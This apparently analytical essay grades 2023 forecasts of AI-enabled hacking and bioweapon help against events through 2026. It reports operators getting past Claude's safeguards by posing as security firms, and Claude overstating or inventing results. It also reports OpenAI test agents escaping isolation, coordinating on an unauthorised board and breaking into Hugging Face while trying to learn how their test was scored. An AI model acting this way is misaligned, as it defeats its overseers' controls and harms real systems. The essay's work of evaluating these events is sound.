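
Forecasters agreed most about phishing. Europol, British officials and the Turing Institute's researchers all expected models to write more convincing messages and tailor them to victims. These warnings overlap with those about impersonation scams and are just as hard to check against a count of cases.

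Predictions differed more about malicious software. Europol's Innovation Lab held workshops with its own experts on how criminals could abuse ChatGPT, according to *The Criminal Use of ChatGPT* (2023). Europol concluded that the chatbot was "an invaluable resource" for criminals with little technical knowledge who wanted malicious code, as quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Europol sees potential for ChatGPT AI to aid fraud, cybercrime and disinformation*. Seven months later the UK Government judged that existing models gave attackers only limited help because they often made things up, though it expected the help to grow. Janjeva and colleagues, who interviewed more than 50 experts, also noted doubts about whether models could write working attack code without a lot of correction.

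In his opening statement in September, Warner said he hoped the hearing would explore how generative models were "lowering the barrier to entry for formerly second-tier cyber powers", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He said in the same sentence that AI could also help more advanced states. Any state that used AI to hack would fit this description, so it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

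Warner said that models could help attackers find software flaws just as readily as they could help programmers. British officials expected AI to help defenders scan for weaknesses. But they thought that finding and repairing flaws with AI might require much more capable models than those of 2023, so defence could lag behind attack in the short term.

Jensen made the strongest claim about automation, telling Warner's committee that adversaries could already attack "at machine speed". The British paper more cautiously suggested that future systems might carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and a companion assessment gave official estimates of the likelihood of automated hacking.

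Janjeva and colleagues best summarized the moderate view. They described generative AI as in many cases "an amplifier of pre-existing cybersecurity risks". They were less sure that it would create kinds of attack unknown to the best hackers, but considered that possibility the most serious in the long run.

### Small gains for attackers in 2024

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving attackers' existing methods.

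A month later OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts used by five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for research, translation, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI thought GPT-4 offered them little beyond what publicly available non-AI tools could do, and Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. In October OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 hacking and influence operations that year and had seen no meaningful breakthrough in the creation of new malicious software. Google reached much the same conclusion about its Gemini models in January 2025.

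AI companies have a commercial reason to play down misuse, and they can see only their own services, so their reports would miss someone who ran LLaMA on a private machine. Still, three companies looking at different users found the same pattern, which matched what the NCSC expected. Iran and North Korea are probably the sort of countries Warner had in mind, and they had gained little from AI by the end of 2024.

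### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much larger role for AI. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators got past the model's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

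Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from examining a network to attacking it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and British officials had identified the same weakness two years earlier.

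The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company named no victims, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic may also benefit from the story, because it sells its models to defenders and its report recommends that security teams use AI. But it had reasons to keep quiet about spies using its product, which makes the basic story more believable.

The operators mostly used publicly available security tools, and their own contribution was to connect those tools to the model. The campaign was new because software carried out most of it, but its methods were familiar. It is also weak evidence about second-tier powers, since China was already one of the strongest.

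A case Anthropic had reported that August was better evidence for Europol's warning. A criminal was selling ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, and seemed unable to build it without Claude's help.

### Record numbers of fixes, then a rise in attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months. Software makers then fixed flaws at record rates, but by 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

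A month later the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

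This is a plausible example of a warning that prevented harm. Site owners acted before attackers could strike widely, the fixes closed the flaws, and attackers succeeded against unpatched machines. However, the known victims were decoys, so nobody can say how bad the damage would have been without the warning.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. The daily rate was about eight times higher in October. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not separate them from other breaches, and a single attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports.

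On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

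Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were using software that security testers had built to probe their clients' defences, and running it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

American agencies gave a similar account. On 17 November the FBI warned that one such tool, ARTEX, greatly reduced the time needed to combine attack methods, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). On 5 December it added that attackers had used AI since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The bureau did not name the targets or the attackers (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*,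 2026). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

These agencies have seen real incidents, but none has published a count that would show how large the rise is. The wave of technology outages in the United States in November is not good evidence either, because officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

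### Were the attacks new?

The NCSC's judgement of November 2026 is the best available test of the claim that AI would amplify old threats. Its specialists wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks they had seen. They credited the AI tools with speed, persistence, thorough searching and low cost. In 2023, the UK Government had predicted that the speed and scale of attacks would increase.

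An old attack can do more damage when it is tried on more organisations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one organisation in 500 has left an old weakness open. A person who can check 50 organisations a week will find one about every ten weeks, while a program that checks 5,000 a week will find ten every week. This is why Horne blamed the danger on flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long.

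However, the NCSC's evidence is biased towards familiar attacks. Current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but the agency warned that future ones might not be. A quiet, unfamiliar attack could easily be missing from its records.

The models are also improving. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two of them had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers had planted no flaws in it, so the models must have found unintended ones. If open models stay six to seven months behind on such tasks, anyone could have a similar ability by the middle of 2027. That would still be a faster way of doing what skilled hackers already do. The Turing Institute's researchers had been unsure about attacks that even the best hackers would not have thought of, and there is no public example of one.

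British officials were also right to worry that defence would lag. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, because autonomous defences were not yet reliable enough to trust. Defenders seem to have been ahead in finding security flaws that summer, however. The British paper had expected attacks to become too fast for defenders who relied on people. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI now wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but to have a person approve payments.

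### The Hugging Face break-in

Nearly every forecast assumed that a person would direct the attack. Russell was an exception. In July 2023 he asked senators to require "a kill switch that must be activated if systems break into other computers" or copy themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

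The OpenAI incident was extreme, but other companies had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Russell's testimony shows that at least one expert had publicly foreseen this kind of event, but he was proposing a rule and did not estimate when or how often systems would break into other computers.

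A kill switch would have been possible in this case, because the agents depended on a company that could shut them down. Somebody would first have had to notice the attack, and Russell's short statement did not explain how a developer would notice it. The proposal is much weaker against the criminals the NCSC described, because some of them use open models.

### The same forecasts at three dates

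The forecasts had no deadlines, and most of the verdicts depend on the year in which they are judged. The table shows how the main claims would have scored at three dates.

| Claim | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper | Partly borne out | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| AI gives weaker attackers abilities that they lacked | Not borne out | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
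| AI finds software flaws on a large scale | Not borne out | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| AI does most of the work in an intrusion | Not borne out | Partly borne out, with people approving key steps | Borne out |
| AI creates wholly new kinds of attack | Not borne out | Not borne out | Not borne out |

It was fair to call most of the warnings exaggerated at the end of 2024, but not two years later. The evidence also changed within weeks. On 3 November 2026, experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly found flaws. By 24 November, the NCSC was saying that a rise had begun in September. Victims often take weeks to notice and report a break-in, so the figures for late 2026 will probably change again.

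Forecasters who implied that the danger was immediate were wrong about the timing. Jensen's remark about attacks at machine speed fits 2026 far better than the year he made it. But organisations needed time to repair old weaknesses, so a legislator who responded to the warnings in 2023 by funding basic security would have spent the money well.

| Forecaster | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
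|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | March 2023 | Government analysts | Malicious software: ChatGPT is invaluable to unskilled criminals who want harmful code | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score; overstated at the time |
| Russell | July 2023 | Academic | Automation: a kill switch must stop systems that break into other computers | None; a proposal | Too vague to score; the Hugging Face break-in fits |
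| Warner | September 2023 | Legislator | Malicious use by states: AI lowers the barrier for second-tier cyber powers | None | Too vague to score; little sign of it by the end of 2024 |
| Jensen | September 2023 | Think tank | Automation: adversaries can attack at machine speed | "Now into the foreseeable future" | Too vague to score; fits 2026, not 2023 |
| UK Government | October 2023 | Government analysts | Speed: future AI will increase the scale and speed of attacks | None | Too vague to score; fits the record by late 2026 |
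| UK Government | October 2023 | Government analysts | Automation: AI systems may carry out cyberattacks by themselves | None | Too vague to score; fits the record by July 2026 |
| Janjeva and colleagues | December 2023 | Academics | Novelty: AI mostly amplifies existing risks, and wholly new attacks are less certain | None | Too vague to score; fits the record so far |

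## Help with biological weapons

Hackers can now automate most of a break-in, but making a biological weapon still requires obtaining materials and doing skilled laboratory work. In July 2023, Amodei told senators that AI might soon remove much of that difficulty. Few warnings that year were as specific. He named particular years, which are now nearly over, explained his reasoning and attached a condition.

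### What Amodei told the senators

Amodei said some steps in making biological weapons require knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", and that this helps protect people from attacks. Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity experts, who found that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in "all the missing pieces". Many more people could then, he said, "carry out large-scale biological attacks".

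At the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. On the biological risks, Amodei said, "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". If nothing restrained what people could do with AI by then, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time".

In his spoken testimony, Amodei gave the condition long after the forecast, so it is easy to miss. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, put the two in one sentence, saying the danger would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The strength of the forecast also varied. Amodei first spoke of a "substantial risk", but under questioning he said the risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", and Blumenthal gave the timeline as two years. The written testimony is the most careful statement and the fairest one to score.

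Amodei extrapolated trends in computing. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over the two to three years of his forecast.

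The weak part of the argument is the step from computing to biology. The testimony does not explain how much a thousandfold increase in effective computing would improve a model's advice on laboratory work, and Anthropic offered the details of its own tests only in private briefings.

### Evidence and opinions from the same year

A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had suggested the same a month earlier. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described how students with no scientific training tried to get chatbots to help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make such pathogens widely accessible as soon as somebody credibly identified them,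 "even to people with little or no laboratory training". But nobody tested whether the advice would work, and no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had helped.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished the risks of language models from those of specialised biological design tools. It argued that few people could cause large-scale biological harm at the time, and that language models might give many more people access to existing knowledge and abilities. Amodei also feared this.

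On 19 September 2023, a group of senators heard experts disagree about how much AI mattered. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government, said existing AI could help non-state groups with attacks that would cause pandemics, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). He saw information as the last barrier to such attacks. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, he said, but a pandemic spreads through people's own cells.

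Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same hearing that "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that other measures were probably more urgent. If he was right, a chatbot would add little to what a determined person could already find. Alstott and Murdick still agreed that companies that make DNA to order should screen their orders, which would help regardless of who was right about chatbots.

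Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the senators that the American biological weapons programme in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. Officials at the time thought that no smaller programme would work. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists, which Allen took as a sign that the barriers were falling. But the cult's biological attacks failed despite its scientists' training, so sceptics could reasonably conclude that hands-on skill and materials were still the main obstacles. British officials also expected physical barriers to persist.

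At the hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire said a researcher had told senators the previous week that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI to give instructions for developing a biological weapon. As with the MIT exercise, getting instructions from a model does not show that they are correct or that a novice could follow them.

When Hassan asked about the risk, Alstott said that RAND was comparing teams that had AI with teams that did not. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the results. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

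The language models "did not measurably change the risk", according to RAND. Plans from the teams with AI were slightly less viable than plans from the teams without it, and no team produced a workable one, DailyAI reported in January 2024. RAND's Mouton told reporters that later models might still close the gap. His team acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each group, as *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* highlights.

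This result does not directly contradict what Alstott said in September. A model can help an attacker with advice that the attacker could have found online, and a study has to include an internet-only group to find out whether the model makes a difference. Much of the disagreement in 2023 arose because some people were asking whether a model could help an attacker, while others were asking whether it helped more than the internet alone.

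On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Nine days later Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, asked Congress for a rapid assessment of whether the order would adequately address the most serious biological risks. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months before the two-year mark in Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast.

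### Do models know the missing steps?

Amodei's warning contains three claims that need different evidence. The first is that models would know the missing steps. The second is that people without specialist training would be able to do more in a laboratory with a model's help. The third is that attacks would follow if nobody restrained the models.

The first evidence about what models know comes from the companies' own precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, as Perrigo (2025) reported in *TIME*. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT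 Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions, made about two years after the hearing, show that both companies thought the danger plausible, but they don't establish that the models had the missing knowledge.

In one of Anthropic's tests, two groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial for the other six developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. So in mid-2025, the public evidence from developers about what people could do with a model came mostly from Anthropic, whose chief executive had made the forecast.

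By 2026 Anthropic was more definite. It uses a lower threshold for models that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower threshold. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way and gave it the same protections as Opus 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it acknowledged some uncertainty.

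The June decision came just within the three years Amodei had predicted, and the lower threshold is close to what he had described. But a model can give meaningful help without filling in every missing piece. A trial Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, shows the difference.

Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult-to-make virus whose recipe researchers had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, made 4.3 critical errors on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. The best protocol had two, so nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic had said in advance that it would regard an average below 1.8 as notable.

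A model can get most steps of a protocol right and still be unlikely to get them all right, as a rough calculation shows. If a protocol avoids each of the 18 errors with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it avoids them all is $p^{18}$. An average of 4.3 errors means that $p$ is about 0.76, which gives a chance of about 0.7 percent. At an average of 1.8 errors, $p$ is 0.9 and the chance is 15 percent. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

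The groups were also small. People who used Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 errors on average. In an earlier trial, people who used the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6, though they had four days to finish instead of three. An apparent decline of that size from one model to the next suggests that the differences between models are uncertain too.

Models do far better on examination questions. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with 0.221 for the average expert. But when more than a dozen specialists questioned the model about possible weapons, most rated it as a tool that would save an expert meaningful time, and none gave it the highest rating. They complained that it proposed overcomplicated methods, stated guesses as confidently as established facts and elaborated on users' bad ideas without challenging them. One suggested that the model might seem most helpful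 on subjects users know least about, partly because they cannot see its mistakes.

Outsiders can't easily check where Anthropic sets its thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that in 2026 the company rewrote its higher threshold, which had concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to require that a model do the job of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but in June it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have met the old threshold. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, found that the company's conclusion about the higher threshold rested mostly on people's judgements of the model's weaknesses in strategy and expert advice.

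Amodei's forecast depends on the lower threshold, so this dispute does not change its score. Anthropic has conflicting interests in finding its models dangerous, because such a finding supports its chief executive's warning but also obliges the company to pay for safeguards that can annoy customers.

### Do novices do better in a laboratory?

The best evidence about laboratory work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters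 that normally block dangerous requests. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the tasks used a harmless virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

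Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI. Specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had predicted a very different result.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
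| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. They predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, or about 21 people, but four did. It is less certain that they were wrong about the benefit of AI. They expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The measured ratio was 0.79, but so few people succeeded that the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

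Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often at keeping human cells alive (69 percent, compared with 55 percent of the others) and did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

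The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI fell among participants who had access to it and rose among those who did not.

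The trial included Claude Opus 4, on which Anthropic had tightened safeguards a month earlier because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. The trial does not show that the precaution was unnecessary, since planning and laboratory work require different kinds of help. It does cast doubt on the prediction by Soice and colleagues that chatbots would give people without laboratory training access to pandemic agents. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even though they had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials.

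### What newer models change

The trial ended two years after the hearing, at the early end of Amodei's range, so it does not show what novices could do with the models of mid-2026. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

Some of these obstacles have probably shrunk. The models' wrong DNA sequences came from errors of knowledge and calculation, which newer models make less often. People are also getting better at using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photo of their work, though one might have helped it spot a problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI often matched or exceeded experts on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

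It takes practice to learn to keep cells free of contamination or to tell by sight whether they are healthy, and better answers to questions may help much less with these skills. Anthropic made a similar point about its own tests in 2026, noting that a large gap remains between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, and said it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill. Until somebody repeats the trial with current models, the claim that AI lets many more people make biological weapons rests on what models can write rather than on what novices have done with their help.

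### Attacks and the effect of safeguards

None of these studies or company reports describes a biological attack, successful or failed, in which the attacker relied on AI. A large attack would have been very hard to hide, but the police or intelligence services could have kept a small or early attempt secret.

It is hard to tell from the absence of attacks whether AI has made them easier, because they were so rare before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a non-state group would carry out a serious biological attack once every 30 years on average without AI. The chance of three years without an attack would be about 90 percent. If AI had tripled the rate, the chance would still be about 74 percent. Three years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence against the warning even if nobody had taken any precautions.

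Amodei's prediction is also harder to judge because it assumed that safeguards would not be put in place. Anthropic and OpenAI did add them, so he could say that his condition was not met. That defence is credible up to a point, since the companies acted before his three years were over and their safeguards targeted the kind of help he had warned about. Anthropic had also pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it could contain such risks, so his own company helped to change the outcome.

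The defence is weaker where those safeguards did not apply. Open-weight models, whose release the July witnesses had argued about, generally trail the leading closed models by several months. If the lag in biology is similar, anyone could download models comparable to those in the Hong trial by early 2026, and British testers have found few safeguards in recent open models. Safeguards on closed models may also be weaker than their owners intend. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that safeguards failed to meaningfully impede novices, and suggests that plausible but misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals. Some would-be attackers have therefore probably had an unrestrained model for most of a year. Either the models were not good enough to enable an attack, or too few people with the other resources needed for one wanted to use them.

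Parts of Amodei's warning can be tested despite its condition, because researchers can switch the safeguards off. Anthropic did this to test what its models knew, and Hong and colleagues did it to test what novices could do. Their results can support or undermine the warning regardless of the safeguards on the public versions. Only his claim about attacks can't be tested fairly, and he never gave a number of attacks or a probability for them.

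Of his other two claims, the one about knowledge was more accurate than the one about its practical effect. Within three years, his own company concluded that its best models could help people with basic training make known weapons, though the biologists who used one in a trial still left critical gaps. The only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, but it tested models a year older than the last ones his forecast covered.

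| Speaker | Date | Kind of forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | June 2023 | Academics | Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people without laboratory training, once somebody identifies them | None | Too vague to score; the 2025 trial points the other way |
| Amodei | July 2023 | Laboratory executive | Knowledge: a substantial risk that AI will fill in all the missing pieces, unless restrained | Two to three years | Partly borne out; models give meaningful help but leave critical gaps |
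| Amodei | July 2023 | Laboratory executive | Practical ability: many more people could carry out large-scale attacks, unless AI is restrained | Two to three years | Not borne out, though the only large trial used mid-2025 models |
| Blumenthal, relaying witnesses | July 2023 | Legislator | The most severe biological dangers are about two years away | July 2025 | Too vague to score; "dangers" could mean abilities or attacks |
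| Alstott, RAND | September 2023 | Think tank | Existing AI can already help non-state groups cause pandemics | None; a description of 2023 | Too vague to score; RAND's study found no measurable change in risk |
| Murdick | September 2023 | Think tank | Information is already easy to get, so chatbots may matter less than people fear | None | Too vague to score; fits the trials up to mid-2025 |

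## Forecasts that came with probabilities

A few forecasters were more precise than Amodei, whose warning of "a substantial risk" that AI would supply the missing steps for a biological weapon could have meant 10 percent or 60. British officials used terms that have official percentage ranges. A tournament held just before ChatGPT's launch collected probabilities from specialists and superforecasters, and an October 2023 survey asked thousands of AI researchers for probabilities and dates. The Brier score suits forecasts like these, and a useful forecaster should score below 0.25, the result of always saying 50 percent.

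### The British officials' probability words

The security assessment that the UK Government published before the Bletchley summit includes a "probability yardstick", which gives a probability range for each of seven phrases. A Brier score needs a single number, so the last column shows the midpoint of each range.

| Phrase | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% |
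| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% |

Five of the officials' main statements use one of these phrases and describe something that an outsider could, at least in principle, check.

The forecasters thought it highly unlikely that open models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. None was, and they trailed by about three months on average. The forecasters also thought it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by then. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

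They also thought progress was unlikely to slow, though they did not say how to measure it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists gains that are hard to reconcile with a slowdown. During 2025, the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, rose from 35 to 82 percent, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 to 41 percent.

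Officials were almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would still hinder anyone who wanted to use AI in a sophisticated physical attack. No known attack contradicts this, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would have.

Officials thought it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI "at the same rate and pace as the general population". This forecast is hard to score because no survey measures how many criminals use AI. The FBI linked 4 percent of reported internet-crime losses in 2025 to AI, and about half of American adults used chatbots, but the FBI figure is a share of money and depends on what victims noticed. The table therefore shows the forecast's score both if it came true and if it didn't.

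| Event | Probability used | Happened by the end of 2025? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open model overtakes the leading commercial ones | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| AI fully automates hacking | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| Progress slows | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| Physical supply chains still hinder attackers | 97.5% | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Criminals adopt AI at the general pace | 85% | Unknown | 0.0225 if yes, 0.7225 if no |

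The average score for the four statements with clear outcomes is 0.051. Adding the statement about criminals gives 0.045 if the officials were right and 0.185 if they were wrong. Using the ends of the probability ranges instead of the midpoints gives a four-statement average between 0.034 and 0.072. In every case the officials did better than someone who always says 50 percent.

This is a good score but weak evidence of skill. If the officials' probabilities had been exactly right, their expected score would have been about 0.143, and there would have been about a 41 percent chance of all four events going the way they leaned. They may have been lucky or slightly too cautious, but four statements are too few to tell which. All four also favoured existing trends continuing, and someone who had predicted that with complete confidence in 2023 would have scored a perfect 0.

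The average also depends on which statements one includes. Officials wrote that open models would almost certainly improve and that larger, better models would almost certainly come out. Few people doubted either, and adding these two statements to the four would lower the average to 0.034.

### April or December 2025?

The officials wrote mostly of risks "to 2025" or "by 2025", but in one passage they referred to the next 18 months, which ended in late April 2025. The choice of date doesn't change the results for the four statements in the average. The result for hacking came closest to changing, because the espionage campaign fell between the two dates.

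The score for another of their statements does depend on the date. Officials wrote that generative AI would "almost certainly enable less-sophisticated threat actors to conduct previously unattainable attacks". In April 2025 the public evidence, mostly from AI companies, showed only small gains for attackers. That August, Anthropic reported the case of the ransomware seller who depended on Claude. On this evidence the statement was wrong in April, with a squared gap of 0.95, and right in December, with a squared gap close to zero.

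The last column below shows how the same forecasts would have fared if the officials had made them for the end of 2026. By then AI agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, so a lenient judge would say that AI had fully automated a break-in.

| Average Brier score | April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four statements with clear outcomes | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.151 |
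| Those four and the one about less-sophisticated attackers | 0.231 | 0.041 | 0.121 |

A single "almost certainly" that comes true a few months late can make a good record look barely better than always saying 50 percent. The verdict for April is also debatable, because the officials did not define an attack. If a schoolboy's fake nude of a classmate counts as one, the statement was true on both dates.

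### Harms that got no number

Many of the most alarming statements in the assessment use no phrase from the yardstick, and nothing that happened in 2025 could have shown them to be wrong. One is the forecast about synthetic media in 2026, and another is that AI could pollute public information with lifelike bots and deepfakes. Misuse by a large organisation "could" lead to cascading failures. AI had "the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities", and it could speed up the fall in the barriers to making weapons. Building AI into critical services "may" leave them dependent on a small number of firms, and building it into physical systems "may" create new ways for them to fail. The officials also worried that excessive public anxiety could stop people from adopting a useful technology.

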